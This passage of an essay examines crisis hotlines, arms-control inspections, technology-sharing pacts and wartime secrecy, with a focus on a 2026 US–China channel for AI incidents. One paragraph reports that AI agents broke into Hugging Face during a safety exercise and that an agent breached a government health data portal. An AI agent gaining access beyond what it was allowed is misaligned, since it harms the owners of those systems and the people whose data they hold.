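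Accidents also interrupted the line, as when a farmer in Finland cut the cable with a plough, and in 1971 the two governments agreed to add satellite links. But a direct line does not help if neither side realises there is something to explain. The line was open throughout Able Archer 83, but American officials did not know how seriously Soviet leaders took the danger, and a Soviet government that feared a surprise attack would probably not have asked the suspected attacker about it.

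A government can also refuse to use a hotline. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* reports that Beijing suspended a hotline with the United States in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. The two countries agreed to reopen it in November 2023 but made little use of it. Suspending the line was a form of protest, and it was strongest when the two governments were most likely to need the line.

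### The US–China channel for AI incidents

In September 2026, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a similar channel for accidents involving AI. The Chinese foreign ministry described it as "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents", according to *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, an AFP report in The Straits Times from before the leaders' November meeting. The leaders also agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House called these talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said they would take place by November.

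Both governments had a recent example of what might go wrong. In July, hundreds of AI agents built with OpenAI's models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise, and Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted by AFP, said that if something similar happened to American or Chinese infrastructure, it was unclear how either government could assure the other that the attack was not deliberate.

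VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, asked specialists what should trigger a warning. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson thought leaders should hear quickly about any incident that affected the command of nuclear weapons. These proposals differ widely. For example, an agent that broke into a minor website would meet Triolo's test but probably not Chan's.

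Triolo thought that each country would first need to make its own AI companies report serious incidents, because a government cannot pass on information it does not have. In Triolo's view, the two governments would then have to agree on a threshold and assign technical staff to the channel.

#### What silence would mean

To see why the threshold matters, suppose an American AI system disables a Chinese hospital network, and China initially thinks an accident and a deliberate attack are equally likely. The United States would stay silent about an attack but would report an accident with probability *r*. If China hears nothing, it should put the probability of an attack at 1/(2 − *r*).

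| Share of accidents that the United States reports | Probability of an attack if China hears nothing |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 50% | 67% |
| 90% | 91% |

A channel that covers most accidents clears up most misunderstandings, but it makes an unreported accident look much more like an attack. The American government might not report an accident because the company involved had not told it, or because officials thought the incident fell below the reporting threshold. China could then mistake the accident for an attack. If both governments knew exactly which incidents the channel covered, silence about an incident below the threshold would not count as evidence of an attack. An attacker might also send a false report of an accident, so reports would need technical details that the other side could check.

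#### The November talks

Two days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wanted each side to be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its own models. When the leaders met, their governments had not publicly settled who would staff the channel for these warnings or what would happen after one was sent.

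The meeting produced broad aims. Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks included this understanding. Xi called for closer coordination on safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, according to the account from Chinese state news agency Xinhua in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI but did not say what they would contain or when the two governments would negotiate them, as KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026)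 reported.

None of these accounts of the outcome mentions an agreed trigger or a named contact, so an official in Beijing or Washington could not learn from them what to report or whom to call. The two governments have made public only that both want a channel. This still helps, because each can now expect the other to take a warning seriously.

Military officials from the two countries held separate talks on crisis communication in Washington on 2 and 3 November. *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (The Korea Times, 2026) reported slow progress on a memorandum on preventing accidents, amid differing views within the American administration. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that the two countries need to get into the habit of talking before an emergency. The hourly tests of the Moscow line created such a habit, at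 least among the operators.

### Inspections, and what else they reveal

Inspectors can check for themselves whether a message sent over a direct line is true. Inspections can also create common knowledge between two governments more directly than an exchange of reports. When an inspector watches the host country destroy a missile, the host sees the inspector watching, and each government can expect both to report the same event.

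States could save a great deal of money by agreeing to have fewer weapons and letting inspectors check, yet they rarely do. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that inspections good enough to reveal cheating may also reveal what an attacker needs to know. In their model, one state might arm in secret, and the other can respond by arming itself or going to war. An agreement can work only if inspections are likely enough to catch cheating that they deter it, but do not reveal so much that the inspecting side would do better to attack or start an arms race.

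If inspections revealed only cheating, some agreement would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. With nearly perfect inspections, the other side would notice any cheating at once and could respond just as it would have without an agreement. So it would lose nothing by trying the agreement first, and both sides would save the cost of an arms race for as long as the agreement lasted.

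#### An agreement that fails on both counts

Suppose East promises not to build a new weapon and lets West inspect its bases. Keeping the agreement is worth 60 to each side. East gets 100 if it builds the weapon unnoticed and 20 if West catches it. Attacking East is worth 30 to West if it has learned nothing from the inspections. Broad inspections raise that value by 1 for each percentage point of their chance of catching East, because West also learns from them where East is weak. Narrow inspections raise it by only 0.4 per point.

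| Chance of catching East | What cheating is worth to East | What attacking is worth to West after broad inspections | What attacking is worth to West after narrow inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 84 | 50 | 38 |
| 40% | 68 | 70 | 46 |
| 60% | 52 | 90 | 54 |
| 80% | 36 | 110 | 62 |

With broad inspections and a 20 percent chance of detection, East cheats. At 60 percent, East would keep its promise, but West would attack. At 40 percent, inspections are too weak to deter East from cheating, yet they reveal enough that West would attack. Neither side could save the agreement by giving the other a larger share of the benefits, because in every row the two sides' gains from breaking it add up to more than 120, the combined value of keeping it.

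With narrow inspections and a 60 percent chance of detection, cheating is worth 52 to East and attacking is worth 54 to West, so both prefer to keep the agreement. Narrow inspections are as likely as broad ones to catch East cheating, but they give West less other information.

#### Iraq's palaces and Britain's empty cupboard

Iraq suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors until the United States invaded in 2003. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on work by Gregory Koblentz, attribute the obstruction to Saddam Hussein's fear for his own safety. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams. He lived in palaces large enough to hide weapons work, and the Special Security Office was responsible both for concealing the weapons programmes and for guarding him. Most of the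 obstruction occurred at places like these.

American officials largely took the obstruction as proof that Iraq had something to hide. The theory of why silence reveals bad news would support that conclusion only if Iraq could have allowed full inspections without much difficulty or risk. A state with nothing illegal to reveal may still refuse to be checked, like the country that found an audit too burdensome.

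Coe and Vaynman conclude that without this conflict between transparency and security, Iraq would have accepted inspections and there would have been no war. The evidence supports their claim about Iraq's motives better than their claim about the war, because a government that wanted to remove Saddam for other reasons might have invaded even if inspectors had satisfied it about the weapons.

Britain faced a similar problem between the two world wars. The great powers limited large warships without inspectors, because a battleship took years to build and spies could see it under construction. Aircraft and armies were harder to limit. A civilian factory could quickly switch to making bombers, so an agreement would have required inspectors to visit factories and depots. Britain refused because its stocks of war material were dangerously low, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness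 of the cupboard". British officials worried about revealing this weakness to their ally France as well as to enemies, because France would then have had reason to doubt Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

Whether an agreement is possible can therefore depend on what it limits. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing the material for nuclear bombs with a ban on turning that material into bombs. Producing the material requires a few large plants that are hard to disguise. Assembling bombs is quick, could happen at many military bases, and resembles ordinary explosives work, so checking for assembly would expose far more of a country's secrets.

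### The inspections of the INF Treaty

The clearest evidence against this pessimism is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in December 1987. It banned all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Satellites could reliably count missiles in fixed silos, but not these, which were small and moved about on launchers, often at night.

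In the first round of negotiations, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections of any missile-related site at any time. The Soviet Union refused, fearing that inspectors would study its other weapons. American officials eventually decided they could not accept their own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors might learn about American stealth technology, radar and industrial methods.

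Negotiations resumed in 1985, and the following year the United States began to look for a narrower arrangement. It proposed permanent monitoring of only one missile factory on each side, with a sensor that could tell whether a missile leaving the gates was of a banned type without revealing the details of permitted ones. The sensor mattered at the Soviet factory in Votkinsk because the factory also made a permitted long-range missile whose first stage looked much like that of a banned one.

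The treaty gave inspectors several ways to check what they had been told:

- they compared the missiles at listed sites with the numbers each side had declared;
- they watched both sides destroy missiles and launchers;
- they could visit listed sites at short notice, up to 20 times a year at first and less often later;
- up to 30 of them could live beside a missile factory and check what came out of its gates.

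By 1991, the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles. The inspectors could not look everywhere, and both governments knew that some cheating might go undetected. Coe and Vaynman argue that an agreement needs only a chance of detection high enough to make cheating unattractive.

The new inspection methods were probably not the only reason for success, because Soviet political leaders also came to see inspections as less harmful. According to Coe and Vaynman, they concluded that their generals were mainly protecting bureaucratic excess and incompetence rather than secrets that affected the balance of power. But the leaders may also have already wanted an agreement for other reasons, such as the cost of the arms race, and so been readier to dismiss the generals' objections. The case shows that narrower inspections can satisfy both sides, but not how much they contributed to the success.

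Inspections make something known only while they continue. Inspections under the INF Treaty ended in 2001. In 2014, the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, based largely on unpublished intelligence, and Russia denied it. In January 2019, Russia displayed the missile's canister to journalists and foreign officials. Everyone saw the same canister, but nobody could use it to judge the missile's range, which was the fact in dispute. The United States left the treaty that August.

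Coe and Vaynman suggest other ways to ease the conflict between transparency and security. Better satellites let a state check more from outside, which allowed an agreement on long-range missiles in 1972 after similar talks had failed in the 1960s. A trusted third party could also inspect everything and report only whether a country was complying. Both sides would have to believe that the third party was impartial and that neither side had placed spies in it, and Iraq had good reason to suspect spies.

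### Sharing discoveries with a rival

An inspected state gives up information and receives restraint in return. Rivals can also offer information as an incentive for restraint. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a technology race in which the leading side shares some of its discoveries and the side behind agrees not to pursue one kind of technology.

Two countries do research over many periods, and neither knows when a breakthrough will come. Each advance brings some benefit, but a new technology may also turn out to harm both countries when someone first uses it. The first country to reach a major milestone, such as an AI that transforms the economy, gains a large prize, and the other suffers a loss. Each country can respond to the other's actions, so one that breaks the pact can expect the race to resume.

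If the leader offers its rival money to stop, this often fails. Suppose the leader is two years ahead, each side's research advances it by one year every year, and a country more than three years behind cannot catch up. If the laggard stops in return for annual payments, it will be four years behind after two years, and the leader will have no reason to keep paying. The laggard foresees this and refuses the deal. A single large payment at the start is no better, because the laggard could take the money and keep racing.

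Now suppose the leader passes on one year's worth of discoveries every year. The laggard stays two years behind without doing the dangerous research itself, and it could resume the race if the leader stopped sharing, which gives the leader a reason to continue. The arrangement also avoids duplicated research, and the laggard does not repeat the leader's mistakes because the leader shares only what it has already tested.

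Whether such a pact is possible depends on how far apart the rivals are. If everyday advances in the technology bring little benefit, the leader can persuade a rival to stay out of the race, provided the rival is far enough behind. If those advances bring more benefit and the final prize is large, the laggard must be close enough to force the leader to bargain. Under some conditions it must not be too close either, because a country that is almost level has a good chance of winning and so gives up more by joining a pact.

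Through sharing, the laggard learns part of what the leader has discovered, but the leader learns little about whether the laggard is keeping its promise. Stafford and Trager find that pacts can survive even if neither side can check the other perfectly. They add that a leader can probably conceal a discovery only by not turning it into products, which is expensive. That expense is less reassuring if the discovery's main value is military or if it speeds up further research.

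Stafford and Trager's historical example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to seek them and receive help with civilian nuclear energy. About forty countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have. As Stafford and Trager acknowledge, alliances with nuclear powers also explain some of this restraint, so we can't tell from these numbers alone how much the help contributed.

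The shared knowledge may also help with the forbidden work. India, which never joined the treaty, carried out its first nuclear explosion in 1974 with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Such a pact is safest when the technology the leader shares is of little use for the one the laggard gives up. In AI, the two could be hard to separate because the same methods serve many purposes. Sharing also keeps the rivals close together, so they would be close if the pact collapsed and the race resumed. In some models of AI races, competitors who can see each other have the most reason to cut corners when they are close.

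### Soviet pilots over Korea

All these arrangements try to make more facts known to more people. Sometimes rivals have avoided a wider war by doing the opposite.

From November 1950 until the armistice of July 1953, Soviet pilots secretly fought American pilots in the Korean War, flying aircraft with Chinese or North Korean markings. The political scientist Austin Carson examines the episode in the article *Facing Off and Saving Face* (2015) and a later book, *Secret Wars*. Soviet archives and interviews with former pilots revealed the secret in the early 1990s (Arbitter, *Book Review*, 2020). American documents then showed that US officials had known about the pilots and helped keep the secret.

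Carson asks why the United States would protect its enemy's secret when exposing it might have embarrassed the Soviet Union. According to Lawfare, he answers that both governments wanted to keep the war from spreading. If the American public had learned that Soviet pilots were killing Americans, it might have demanded retaliation against the Soviet Union itself. ISSF's *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars* adds that hiding an intervention can also signal to the other side that a government intends to keep it limited.

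The restraint game can represent public pressure. Suppose a government that holds back after the fighting becomes public suffers a penalty of *a* at home. Restraint is then worth 4*p* − *a* on average, while pressing on is still worth *p* + 2, so the critical confidence rises from 2/3 to (2 + *a*)/3.

| Penalty at home for holding back | Critical confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 67% |
| 0.5 | 83% |
| 1 | 100% |
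| More than 1 | Restraint never pays |

If the penalty is more than 1 for both governments, each will press on even if it is sure the other will hold back. Publicity has then turned the game into a prisoner's dilemma, and each government gets 2 instead of 4.

The Soviet government had good reason to assume that the Americans would detect its pilots, and American silence gave it some reason to think that the Americans wanted limits too. The two governments may never have had common knowledge of this understanding in the strict sense, since neither acknowledged it to the other, but they were evidently confident enough to continue without it.

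We cannot know what would have happened if Washington had announced the truth. China's intervention offers a partial comparison, because it was public from late 1950. General Douglas MacArthur and many politicians pressed for attacks on China itself, so the pressure that Carson describes was real. But President Harry Truman resisted it and dismissed MacArthur in April 1951. A government can therefore withstand public demands to escalate, though it may suffer badly for it politically. It is uncertain whether Truman could also have resisted demands to retaliate against a second enemy, this one with nuclear weapons.

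### What separates these cases from those where publicity helps

Roosevelt's 1933 address on the banks could help because it changed what depositors expected of each other. The governments fighting in Korea already had some confidence that both wanted a limited war, so publicity would have added less. It would also have given voters and politicians a chance to punish either government for holding back.

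The content of an announcement matters as much as its audience, as the panic after Michigan's banks closed showed. A public finding that both sides have destroyed their missiles makes restraint safer for each, but a public finding that one side has killed the other's pilots makes restraint harder to defend, even if both governments already knew about the killings.

Rivals can sometimes share facts with one audience and keep them from another, as Kennedy did when he privately promised the Soviets that he would remove the missiles from Turkey. Such an understanding can be common knowledge between two governments while outsiders know nothing of it. But secrecy also harms citizens. Americans could not judge a war in which their government concealed who was fighting them, and a government that merely wants to hide a mistake can use the same excuse for secrecy.

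The governments using the US–China channel will face this choice whenever an AI system in one country causes damage in the other. A private warning could let one government explain an accident before the public in the other country demands revenge. Triolo thought the channel's durability in tense times would depend on how well it protected sensitive information. But if the faulty system is also running in other countries, their hospitals and power companies need the warning too, and a channel between two governments will not reach them.
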